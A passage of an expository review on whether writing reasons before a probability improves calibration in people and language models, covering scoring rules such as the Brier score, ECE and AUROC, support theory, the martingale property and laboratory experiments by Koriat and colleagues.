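# Does giving reasons before a probability improve calibration in people and language models?

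## The question and how calibration is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone gives to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Psychologists have studied calibration in people for decades, and computer scientists now measure it in much the same way in language models. A common piece of advice in both fields is to list considerations for and against a statement before giving a probability. Listing them might make the probability more accurate, do nothing, or reinforce a first guess, and the effect could depend on whether the reasons come before or after the probability.

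In a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin wrote that hard decisions are difficult mainly because people never have all the reasons on both sides in mind at once, so their inclination shifts with the reasons they are considering. He recommended listing the reasons on paper in two columns, one for each side. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, gives forecasters similar advice in *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*. It tells them to acknowledge the counterargument to any good policy argument and to list in advance the signs that would move them towards the other side.

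Franklin also supplied the objection in his *Autobiography*, where he describes a lapse from a vegetarian diet. When some cod came hot out of the pan, he remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of larger ones and concluded that if fish eat one another, people may eat fish. He remarked that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, who can find or make a reason for anything. A judge (here, any person or model that states a probability) who lists reasons this way ends up with the original guess and a set of arguments for it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) turned this worry into the hypothesis that people pick an answer, then assess their confidence by looking mostly at the evidence that favours it. Entrenchment occurs when the probability moves further in the direction of the first impression without new evidence to justify the move.

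### Calibration and overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true statements among those assigned a given probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements a judge assigns a probability of 0.80 should be true. The judge is overconfident if only 70% of them are true and underconfident if 95% are.

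Calibration is a property of many judgements together. A judge who assigns 0.70 to one statement that proves false may still be well calibrated. But in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a judge assigns 0.70 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, so the judge is clearly miscalibrated. To measure calibration, researchers group judgements with similar probabilities, such as those from 0.60 to 0.69, and compare the average probability in each group with the share that came true.

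Measuring calibration therefore takes many answers. Koriat and colleagues had ten answers per person in each condition of their first experiment. They found measures based on so few answers extremely unstable, so they pooled everyone's answers before computing any. The choice of questions also affects the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about deceptive items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. On a short test full of these, most people pick the wrong answer and look overconfident, however well calibrated they are on other questions.

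Overconfidence can be summarized as the mean stated probability of being right minus the share of answers that are right, when that difference is positive. If someone states a probability of 0.90 for each of 100 answers and 75 are right, overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. This example is realistic, since Koriat and colleagues report that people are typically right about 75% of the time when they state a probability of 0.90.

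### The Brier score

The most common overall measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, writes it as

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - d_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the probability and $d_i$ is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who puts probability 1 on everything false and 0 on everything true scores 1. Someone who says 0.50 every time scores 0.25, whatever happens.

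In the example, each of the 75 right answers contributes (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 25 wrong ones contributes (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.75 + 20.25 = 21, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.21. Nearly all of it comes from the wrong answers. If the judge had said 0.75 every time, the right answers would have contributed 0.0625 each and the wrong ones 0.5625 each, for a score of 0.1875.

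The difference is 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared, the square of the overconfidence. This is no accident. Yates shows that a judge who always states the same number $c$, when a share $\bar d$ of the statements is true, scores

$$\bar d(1-\bar d) + (c-\bar d)^2.$$

The first term is the score of a judge who states exactly the right average, and the second is the penalty for missing it. The same algebra shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. If a judge believes that a statement has probability $p$ of being true and writes $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $c$ equals $p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when stating any number other than one's actual belief makes the expected score worse.

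Raw Brier scores can mislead, though, when the questions differ. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate the chance that their patients have some disease. Doctor A scores 0.13 and Doctor B 0.23, but 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. A doctor who gave every patient the group's base rate would have scored 0.09 with A's patients and 0.2475 with B's. A therefore did worse than the base rate and B did better, even though A's raw score is much better than B's.

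### Calibrated but uninformative

The judge who says 0.75 for all 100 answers is perfectly calibrated, but those probabilities are useless for finding the 25 mistakes. They lack discrimination, which is how well probabilities separate answers that turn out true from those that turn out false.

Work on language models usually reports one measure for each property. For calibration it is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of similar confidence, weighted by group size. With $n$ answers in groups $B_1$ to $B_M$,

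$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the group and conf is the mean confidence. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries a higher probability than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking.

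An example with four imaginary judges shows how much results can differ from one measure to another. All four answer the same 100 questions and get the same 75 right.

| Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 for 50 answers, all right; 0.50 for 50 answers, 25 right | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.83 |
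| 0.95 for each right answer; 0.85 for each wrong one | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 1 |

The judge in the last row has the worst ECE of the four but is the most useful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could discard every answer given at 0.85 and keep only correct ones. Yates makes the same point with two stock analysts. When Analyst A gives a 20% chance of a rise, prices rise 20% of the time, and when A gives 70%, they rise 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, prices always rise, and when B says 70%, they never do. An investor could make a fortune by betting against B's forecasts. Yates considered discrimination the more fundamental skill and thought psychologists had become preoccupied with calibration because a neat diagonal line on a graph looks right.

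The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the Brier score that keeps the two apart. For a judge who answers a question and then rates the answer, it comes to

$$\text{Brier} = \bar d(1-\bar d) + \text{calibration} - \text{resolution}.$$

Here calibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share right in each group. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share right and the overall share right, so it is zero for anyone who always states the same probability. For the judge in the third row, the sum is 0.1875 + 0 − 0.0625 = 0.125.

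Writing reasons could therefore lower a Brier score in three ways. The judge might choose better answers, which changes $\bar d$. The judge's probabilities might move closer to the hit rate on average. Or the judge might get better at telling strong answers from weak ones. If an instruction to list reasons only makes people lower every probability by 0.15, it will fully correct the calibration of the judge in the first row without helping that judge tell which answers are wrong.

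This distinction matters in practice for language models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled confidence statements from three small models on mathematics problems. Most were one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Training one of the models with a reward for good Brier scores mostly shifted its confidence statements from one set of common values to another. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve.

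### Two kinds of probability

Studies of reasons and calibration often mix the chance that the judge's own answer is right with the chance that some event will happen.

Most laboratory studies of people use general-knowledge questions. A typical item from Lichtenstein and colleagues is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person picks an answer and states a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it is correct. In another format, the experimenter supplies a single statement, such as that absinthe is a precious stone, and the person gives a probability between 0 and 1 that it is true. Forecasting studies use questions about future events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a government will fall by June.

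Yates distinguishes general-knowledge questions from forecasts. An almanac can settle a general-knowledge question, so a probability on one reports only the judge's state of knowledge. A forecast also depends on how predictable the event is from the information now available. Someone guessing between two possible answers to a general-knowledge question is right to say 0.5, but for a future event 0.5 is a strong claim, and a bad one if such events happen one time in twenty. Participants in Yates's study tended to fall back on 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event.

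Reasons also work differently in the two settings. On a general-knowledge question, they support or contradict the answer the judge has chosen. Listing them may lead the judge to switch answers, and the probability then applies to a different statement. In a forecast, the event stays the same. A forecast can also be overconfident even when its probability is too low. A forecaster who gives 0.10 to events that happen 25% of the time has put 0.90 on their not happening, but is right only 75% of the time.

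### The orders that studies compare

In the usual control condition, the judge states a probability and writes no reasons. Researchers compare this with several ways of adding a rationale, meaning the written reasons that accompany a probability.

The judge can write reasons, then choose an answer, then give a probability, as in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment. In their second, people chose an answer, wrote a reason or two, and then gave a probability. Both orders count as reasons-first because the reasons precede the probability, but in the second the judge already has an answer to defend when writing the reasons. In a number-first order, the judge gives the probability before any reasons. Asking for reasons can then change the probability only if the judge may revise it, or if knowing it will have to be justified affects the judge's initial choice of number.

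Instructions also vary in what the judge has to write. Some leave the choice of reasons open. With "consider the alternative", the judge writes reasons why another answer or outcome could be right, and with "consider the unknowns", the judge writes down missing information that would help settle the question.

Experimenters can only partly control whether people think of reasons before they answer. Koriat and colleagues conceded that they could not stop participants from silently choosing an answer before listing reasons.

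### How a language model produces a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A probability stated at the start of a reply therefore cannot depend on the reasons that follow, but it can influence them.

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a question before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before it replies. OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning tokens with its o1 models in September 2024. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that customers paid for these tokens but could not read them. OpenAI's current guide, *Reasoning models*,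 still describes them as invisible to developers who use its programming interface. Hidden reasoning complicates any comparison between giving reasons first and giving the probability first, because a reasoning model that gives the number first, as instructed, may already have written pages of hidden text about the question.

The number is usually verbalized confidence, a probability that the model states in words or digits. Researchers can also estimate confidence from the model's token probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Verbalized confidence needs only one reply and is what an ordinary user sees, but it is generated text like the rest of the reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they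 do. That fairly describes a model that has only learned to continue human text. It fits less well once developers reward a model for stating probabilities that match its results, as Wang and colleagues did.

A probability can refer to different things depending on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a probability stated before the chain of thought from one stated after the answer. The first can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, while the second estimates how likely the particular answer it gave is to be correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before reasoning, the best probability is 0.6 on every attempt, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. After answering, an ideal judge would state 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the four wrong ones, which gives a perfect Brier score of 0.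 The later probability may therefore score better because there is a finished answer to assess, whether or not writing out the reasons improved the model's judgement.

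## Why giving reasons could raise or lower accuracy

### Biased search for reasons

Koriat and colleagues split a confidence judgement into two stages. People first search memory until they reach an answer, then review the evidence and decide how sure to be. During the search, they think of reasons for an answer more readily than reasons against it. During the review, they tend to disregard evidence that contradicts the answer they chose.

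If this biased-search account is right, listing supporting reasons should change nothing, since people already have them in mind when they choose a number. Listing contradicting reasons should lower confidence and sometimes lead to a better answer. The effect of listing both is less clear, because someone who starts with a supporting reason may treat objections as minor qualifications to it. Koriat and colleagues' own experiments mostly fit this pattern.

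But a person could also weigh the evidence fairly and still be overconfident, by turning a feeling of doubt into the wrong number. Listing reasons would not fix that, though practice might. Koriat and colleagues cite a training programme that gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people simply learned to adjust their numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so turning doubt into the wrong number is probably not the only cause of overconfidence.

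Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option Fixation*, propose a different bias. In their model, a person notices which option feels more familiar, uses it as a cue to search memory, and builds an explanation of why it is true, giving the other option hardly any thought. If so, merely drawing people's attention to the second option should help substantially. It should not help much if, as the biased-search account holds, people consider both options but collect slanted reasons.

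Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students a personal finance quiz with two options per question. Some students judged the options together. Others gave a separate probability that each option was true, as if it were the only one on the screen, and the researchers rescaled each pair to sum to 1. Judging the options separately reduced confidence and overconfidence, with no significant change in the share of right answers. The students didn't have to write reasons, so part of the benefit of a "consider the alternative" instruction may come from just looking at the alternative.

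### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description, or hypothesis, has a support value $s$, which is the strength of the evidence the judge sees for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the probability that hypothesis A holds rather than B, when exactly one of them is true, as

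$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

The theory also assumes that a more detailed description generally has at least as much support. If A splits into two cases that cannot both happen, $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$s(A)\le s(A_1\text{ or }A_2)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2).$$

Psychologists call listing the specific cases an event includes "unpacking". It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make the ones they had already thought of stand out more.

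Suppose a forecaster assigns support of 2 to a government falling by June and 3 to its surviving. The probability that it falls is 2/5, or 0.40. The forecaster then writes down that the government could lose a confidence vote, that the coalition could split or that the prime minister could resign. Support for a fall rises to 3 and the probability to 3/6, or 0.50, though the forecaster has learned nothing new. If the forecaster had instead listed ways the government could survive, and support for survival had risen from 3 to 4, the probability of a fall would have dropped to 2/6, or 0.33. So on this theory supporting reasons can make a forecast less accurate, whereas on the biased-search account they neither help nor harm it.

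In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the same effect when they described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and put 50% on the last. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. They put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, one of the two original diagnoses, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one. The researchers suggest that naming specific alternatives to a favoured diagnosis could reduce overconfidence.

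They also had 52 expert physicians each judge one of four prognoses for a heart attack patient. The prognoses covered every possibility without overlap, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When the only outcomes were survival or death in hospital, medical students' averages added up to 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply inflating whatever outcome they are judging.

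When there are more than two possible outcomes, evidence spread evenly across them can raise the probabilities people give. Koehler and colleagues told students that "Greg" was majoring in one of four social sciences, and had them judge the probability of individual majors. When the students knew of only one course he had taken, the average probabilities for the four majors added up to 1.48. When the researchers added facts that each pointed to a different major, the total was 1.88. They suggest that the stronger the case for one outcome, the less carefully people think about the others. Someone who writes a case for each candidate in an election could therefore end up too confident in all of them.

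The effect may be small in practice. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked 32 people who had experience planning searches to estimate the probabilities of where a missing hunter might be. They gave their estimates, considered either five parts of the search area or five ways he could have left it, and then estimated again. The probability that he had left the area rose from 0.19 to 0.22 among those who considered ways out, and fell from 0.16 to 0.14 among those who considered parts of the area. Only 11 of the 32 raised the probability of the hypothesis they had unpacked.

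Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples made no difference, while listing atypical ones lowered the category's probability. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) gives the example of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", which people judge less likely than death from "a disease". The examples seem to displace the more common diseases that people would otherwise have thought of. In that paper's own experiments, diverse examples led to higher probabilities than similar ones. A forecaster who lists three far-fetched ways for a government to fall may therefore judge its fall less likely than before.

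Totals above 100% do not prove that people are biased, either. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains them by random error in memory. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling past cases, and misread each case with probability $d$. An event with true frequency $p$ then gets an average estimate of

$$(1-d)p+d(1-p)=p+d(1-2p).$$

For two complementary outcomes, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1. For $n$ outcomes that cover every possibility, the estimates add up to $1+d(n-2)$, which is 1.2 with four outcomes and $d=0.1$. To reach their total of 1.64, the physicians would have to misread about a third of the cases they recalled, which is a high error rate to attribute to noise alone.

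### Ease of recall, anchors and missing evidence

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so the number of reasons may matter as well as their content. Thinking of two objections quickly may lower confidence, while struggling to find a tenth may restore it, even though ten objections are more evidence than two. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found a related effect in six studies. Describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to think of, because the longer description was harder to process.

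Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number that the judge has already considered. The judge may adjust from the number but stop too soon, or the number may bring to mind facts that agree with it. In either case, a judge who states a probability, writes reasons and then revises should end up closer to the initial number than if they had written the reasons first. This can help when the initial number is good and the reasons are poor.

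Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they neglect missing evidence. For example, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Noticing that gap should have made them less sure whether he had weapons of mass destruction, even though it would not have settled the question. Walters and colleagues predict that thinking about unknowns moves probabilities towards $1/n$ when there are $n$ possible answers. This lowers confidence without changing the chosen answer, whereas thinking of a reason against that answer can make people switch.

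The judge must know enough about the subject to notice what evidence is missing. For example, an analyst has to know that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium to think of asking whether Iraq has any. Moving a forecast towards $1/n$, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, is also questionable, because uncertainty about a particular case is a better reason to move towards the base rate.

### What reasons do to the Brier score

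The effect of changing probabilities on the Brier score depends on how well the changes track the truth, whatever causes them. Suppose 60% of a large set of events happen, and a judge starts at 0.6 for each. The formula in the previous section gives a judge who states $c$ for events with frequency $p$ an expected score of $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$. Since $c = p$ here, the score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The judge now writes reasons and ends up at 0.4 for half the events and 0.8 for the other half. The average is still 0.6, and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Suppose first that the reasons carry information and the new numbers are calibrated, so that 40% of the first half happen and 80% of the second. The expected score improves to

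$$\tfrac12(0.4\times0.6)+\tfrac12(0.8\times0.2)=0.20.$$

More generally, if the new number $q$ is calibrated and has mean $p$ and variance $v$, the expected score is

$$E[q(1-q)]=E[q]-E[q^2]=p-(p^2+v)=p(1-p)-v.$$

The improvement is exactly the variance, which is the resolution term in Murphy's formula.

If the reasons are noise, 60% of the events in each half happen. Every probability is then 0.2 away from the true frequency, and the expected score worsens to 0.24 + 0.2² = 0.28. The spread in the probabilities worsens the score by 0.04, as much as it improved the score when the reasons were informative.

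On a question with two options, this noise also produces overconfidence. Suppose that before writing reasons, a judge gives an answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Writing reasons then moves the probability to 0.8 half the time and to 0.4 the other half. When it drops to 0.4, the judge switches to the other answer and gives it 0.6, although that answer is right only 40% of the time. Mean confidence rises to 0.70, while the share of right answers falls to 50%. Some psychologists explain overconfidence in general by random error of this kind, and Sieck and colleagues accept that it is enough to produce the effect.

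Averaging reduces the cost of noise. If a judge produces $k$ independent rationales, each ending in a number with variance $v$, the variance of their average is $kv/k^2=v/k$. The expected score is then 0.24 + 0.04/$k$, or 0.25 with four rationales and 0.244 with ten. But if the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the average is

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

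With a correlation of 0.5, the cost never falls below 0.02, however many rationales the judge writes.

Reasons can also shift every forecast in the same direction. If they raise the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 for a set of events, and 60% of those events happen, the average Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.24 + 0.1² = 0.25. This shift adds less to the score than the noise from a single rationale does, but averaging forecasts across rationales does not remove it, because every rationale contains the same error.

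Real reasons are likely to be a mixture of information and noise. Suppose that when the judge's number moves by 0.2, the true frequency moves by only a fraction $\lambda$ of that. The information improves the score by $\lambda^2v$, and the overreaction worsens it by $(1-\lambda)^2v$. The result is

$$0.24-0.04\lambda^2+0.04(1-\lambda)^2=0.24+0.04(1-2\lambda).$$

Giving reasons leaves the judge's score unchanged at $\lambda=0.5$, when events given 0.8 happen 70% of the time and events given 0.4 happen 50% of the time. So reasons can be informative and still fail to improve the score, if the judge moves the probability twice as far as the reasons warrant. A judge who moved it half as far, to 0.5 or 0.7, would score 0.23.

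### The martingale property

In the examples where the judge moves to 0.4 or 0.8, the new number is on average equal to the old one. A sequence of probabilities with this property is a martingale. If $p$ is the probability before writing reasons and $q$ the probability afterwards, the condition is

$$E[q\mid p]=p.$$

By the rules of probability, a rational judge's current probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities the judge might reach after finding reasons, weighted by the chance of finding each set of reasons. If the judge is equally likely to find reasons that lead to 0.4 or to 0.8, the current probability should be ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. A judge who says 0.6 but expects to say 0.7 on average after some thought, and trusts the later number, should already say 0.7.

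A rational judge can sometimes predict whether reasoning will raise or lower a probability, but should expect the average change to be zero. For example, a judge at 0.6 might have an 80% chance of moving up to 0.65 and a 20% chance of falling to 0.4. The judge will probably move up, but the average is still 0.6 because the less likely move down is larger. The rule is often stated as saying that a rational judge cannot predict the direction of the change, which is slightly too strong.

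For language models, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test. They fit a straight line to the change in probability:

$$q-p=\beta_0+\beta_1p+\text{error}.$$

If the martingale property holds, the expected slope $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive slope means that high first numbers tend to rise relative to low ones. He and colleagues report such violations across many models and prompts, and treat them as entrenchment. If reasons added 0.1 to every probability, the slope would still be zero and only the intercept $\beta_0$ would show the change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to one question. If the property holds, the model's probabilities do not drift systematically as it conditions on more of its own answers, and they settle towards a limit.

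A judge can satisfy the martingale property and still be inaccurate. The judge with pure noise, for example, satisfies it but scores 0.28. Violating the property can also improve the score. If a judge always says 0.90 but is right 75% of the time, it will score better when giving reasons reliably lowers its answer to 0.75. An instruction to consider the alternative violates the property whenever it predictably corrects overconfidence. A predictable change is a flaw only if the first probability was already the best the judge could give.

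### Where people and models depart from the ideal

Writing down reasons can add information to a forecast even when no new evidence has arrived. People recall facts piecemeal, and a language model can use the text of its chain of thought to carry out steps that it could not complete before writing its first word. An ideal reasoner, by contrast, would gain nothing from writing down reasons it already knew, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from them.

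The calculation also assumes a calibrated starting point. If a person or model starts out overconfident, a push towards lower probabilities may help even if the reasons are poor. The assumption that changes in the probability average out to zero is doubtful for people if they search memory in the biased way that Koriat and colleagues describe, and for models given the violations He and colleagues report.

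Repeated estimates from the same person or language model are not independent, but for different reasons. A person who writes a second list remembers the first list and the first number. A user can run a language model each time with no record of its earlier attempts, so averaging many replies removes the random variation between them. But all the replies come from the same trained model, and any bias they share remains. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found both systematic errors and random variation in the models of the time. The models' probabilities broke the rules of probability theory in ways that resembled human errors, and repeated judgements of the same event varied most for probabilities in the middle of the range.

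## Laboratory experiments in which people list reasons for and against

### Writing out every reason before answering

The classic test of listing reasons is the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues. They recruited 73 paid volunteers through the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Each volunteer began with ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, they chose an answer and gave a probability that it was right.

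People then answered ten new questions, each on its own page with an empty table. The table had a column for each answer, a row for reasons in favour and a row for reasons against. They were asked to write down every reason they could find, including vague memories and gut feelings, and to rate each reason's strength from 1 to 7. They chose an answer and stated a probability only after filling in the table. Each question took about three minutes.

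Five people left out probabilities or misused the scale. The other 68 gave 680 answers in each condition.

| Measure | No reasons | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Calibration term of the Brier score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution term of the Brier score | 0.009 | 0.018 |

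Overconfidence fell by more than two-thirds, and Koriat and colleagues described the calibration as among the best they had seen. People gave probabilities of 0.5 more often and 1.0 less often. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given a probability of 0.9 or more. Listing reasons achieved about as much in one sitting as the 11-session feedback training mentioned in the previous section, which cut overconfidence from 6.3 to 2.0 points on questions of similar difficulty.

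Only 2.3 points of the 6.3-point fall in overconfidence came from lower probabilities, though. The other 4.0 points came from more right answers. Better calibration likewise accounted for less than half of the improvement in the Brier score (0.017 of 0.037), and the rest came from better answers and better resolution.

Neither of those other two improvements was statistically significant. The questions came from an earlier study, where people got about 64.5% right. The volunteers here did slightly worse than that without reasons and slightly better with them, so luck may have exaggerated the difference. If they had scored 64.5% both times, with their stated probabilities unchanged, overconfidence would still have fallen, but by much less, from 7.5 to 5.2 points.

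### Writing one or two reasons after choosing

Filling in a whole table takes a lot of work and doesn't show which kind of reason matters. Koriat and colleagues recruited 200 more volunteers for their second experiment. Everyone first answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For the next 30, they chose an answer, wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason or one of each, and then stated a probability.

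| Reasons written | Share right | Mean stated probability | Overconfidence | Calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting (66 people) | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting (55 people) | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each (68 people) | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

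Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference to calibration, as the biased-search account predicts. People who wrote a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated, and Koriat and colleagues concluded that the contradicting reasons produce the improvement.

The results provide only modest support for that conclusion. Among people who wrote a contradicting reason, the drop in the calibration term was significant, but the drop in overconfidence was not. The calibration term fell by 0.006, the same amount as among people who wrote one reason of each kind, for whom the change was not significant. So the experiment does not establish that writing only a contradicting reason works better than writing one of each. It also involved twelve comparisons (four measures in three groups), and one significant result at the 5% level out of twelve could easily arise by chance.

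People also struggled to write contradicting reasons. Of the 66 people asked to do so, Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 who had written only or mostly supporting reasons, though the calibration result remained significant with them included. People seemed to find it harder to write one contradicting reason than to write one supporting reason, or even one of each. When they wrote one of each, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote both reasons before choosing an answer, but this did not help either.

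### The order of the questions

In both experiments the ordinary questions always came first, so people might have improved through practice, or because they took the task more seriously once it became more demanding.

Koriat and colleagues checked whether calibration improved with practice in the second experiment. The calibration term was 0.014, 0.017 and 0.014 over the three successive sets of ordinary questions, then 0.011, 0.010 and 0.012 over the three sets with reasons. Calibration did not improve steadily within either half, which makes gradual learning unlikely, but this check could not detect a sudden change when the instructions changed.

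The people who wrote supporting reasons are a better control. They also got new instructions at the same point and had extra writing to do, yet they barely improved. The first experiment found the larger effect but had a weaker control, because nobody in it spent three minutes per question on something other than listing reasons.

### Confidence followed only the supporting reasons

In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues could analyse strength ratings from 62 people, who gave about three reasons per question. Over the ten questions, they wrote an average of 18.3 reasons in favour of answers and 13.4 against, and they rated the reasons in favour as slightly stronger.

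The researchers then sorted each reason by how it related to the answer the person chose, and correlated its strength with the stated probability.

| First reason of each type | Correlation of its strength with stated probability |
|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.66 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.39 |
| For the rejected answer | 0.00 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.02 |

People gave their chosen answer an average probability below 0.6 when the first reason they listed for it had a strength below 3, and 0.9 when that reason had a strength of 7. The strength of the objections made no difference to the probability. Adding up the strengths of all the reasons, or counting the reasons, gave much the same pattern.

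This is puzzling if contradicting reasons improve calibration. If writing an objection lowers confidence, a strong one should presumably lower it more than a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to think of objections makes people less sure in general, but that they still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

The correlations may also understate the effect of the objections. In this experiment, people chose their answer after listing reasons, so someone who found a strong reason for the other answer could switch to it, and that reason would then count as a supporting one. The remaining objections were those that hadn't changed anyone's mind. The ratings provide some evidence of this, because reasons against an answer helped predict which answer people chose, though less well than reasons for it did. People who know a lot about a topic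 may also write strong reasons on both sides, which would hide any tendency for objections to lower confidence.

However, if Koriat and colleagues' explanation is right, an instruction that lowers confidence by the same amount whatever objections people come up with is hard to distinguish from simply telling them to be less confident.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In another study, Lichtenstein and Ruth Beyth-Marom gave people ten ordinary questions, then ten new ones for which they had to list supporting and contradicting reasons before answering. Listing reasons did not improve calibration, according to *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a project that the US Office of Naval Research funded from 1980 to 1983. One difference that may matter is that people listed reasons for and against a single answer that the experimenters had picked, rather than for and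 against both answers as in the 1980 table.

The same project included three experiments by Fischhoff and Don MacGregor on forecasts. People predicted events in the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and gave a probability that each prediction was right. The researchers found almost no difference between these probabilities and earlier ones on general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty, so results from quizzes might carry over to forecasts. But Sieck and colleagues list this study, and a 1992 study by Yates and two co-authors, among those that had trouble replicating the benefit of listing reasons.

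In 1985, Stephen Hoch had more success with business students who predicted the results of their own job searches. Listing reasons why a hoped-for result might not happen made their predictions more accurate, but listing reasons why it would happen did not.

Walters and colleagues also found that inviting people to list reasons on both sides had no visible effect on their overconfidence. In their first study, 134 students at the University of Colorado answered ten two-option questions. On three of them, the students also listed everything that made them more or less confident, and they could change their answer and probability as they did so. They were overconfident by 5.2 points on these three questions, which was not significantly different from their overconfidence on the other seven. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different questions.

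Two people who did not know the hypothesis rated how far each of the students' reasons supported the chosen answer, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 was strong support. The average was 5.33, so people who are free to write whatever comes to mind mostly list reasons for the answer they already prefer.

### Explaining why each option could be true

Sieck and colleagues argue that these results are mixed because memory is not organized into reasons for and against, so asking for such reasons disrupts people's search of memory. They had already found that people were less overconfident when they judged each option on its own. In a second experiment, with 141 students and the same personal finance quiz, they added a writing task.

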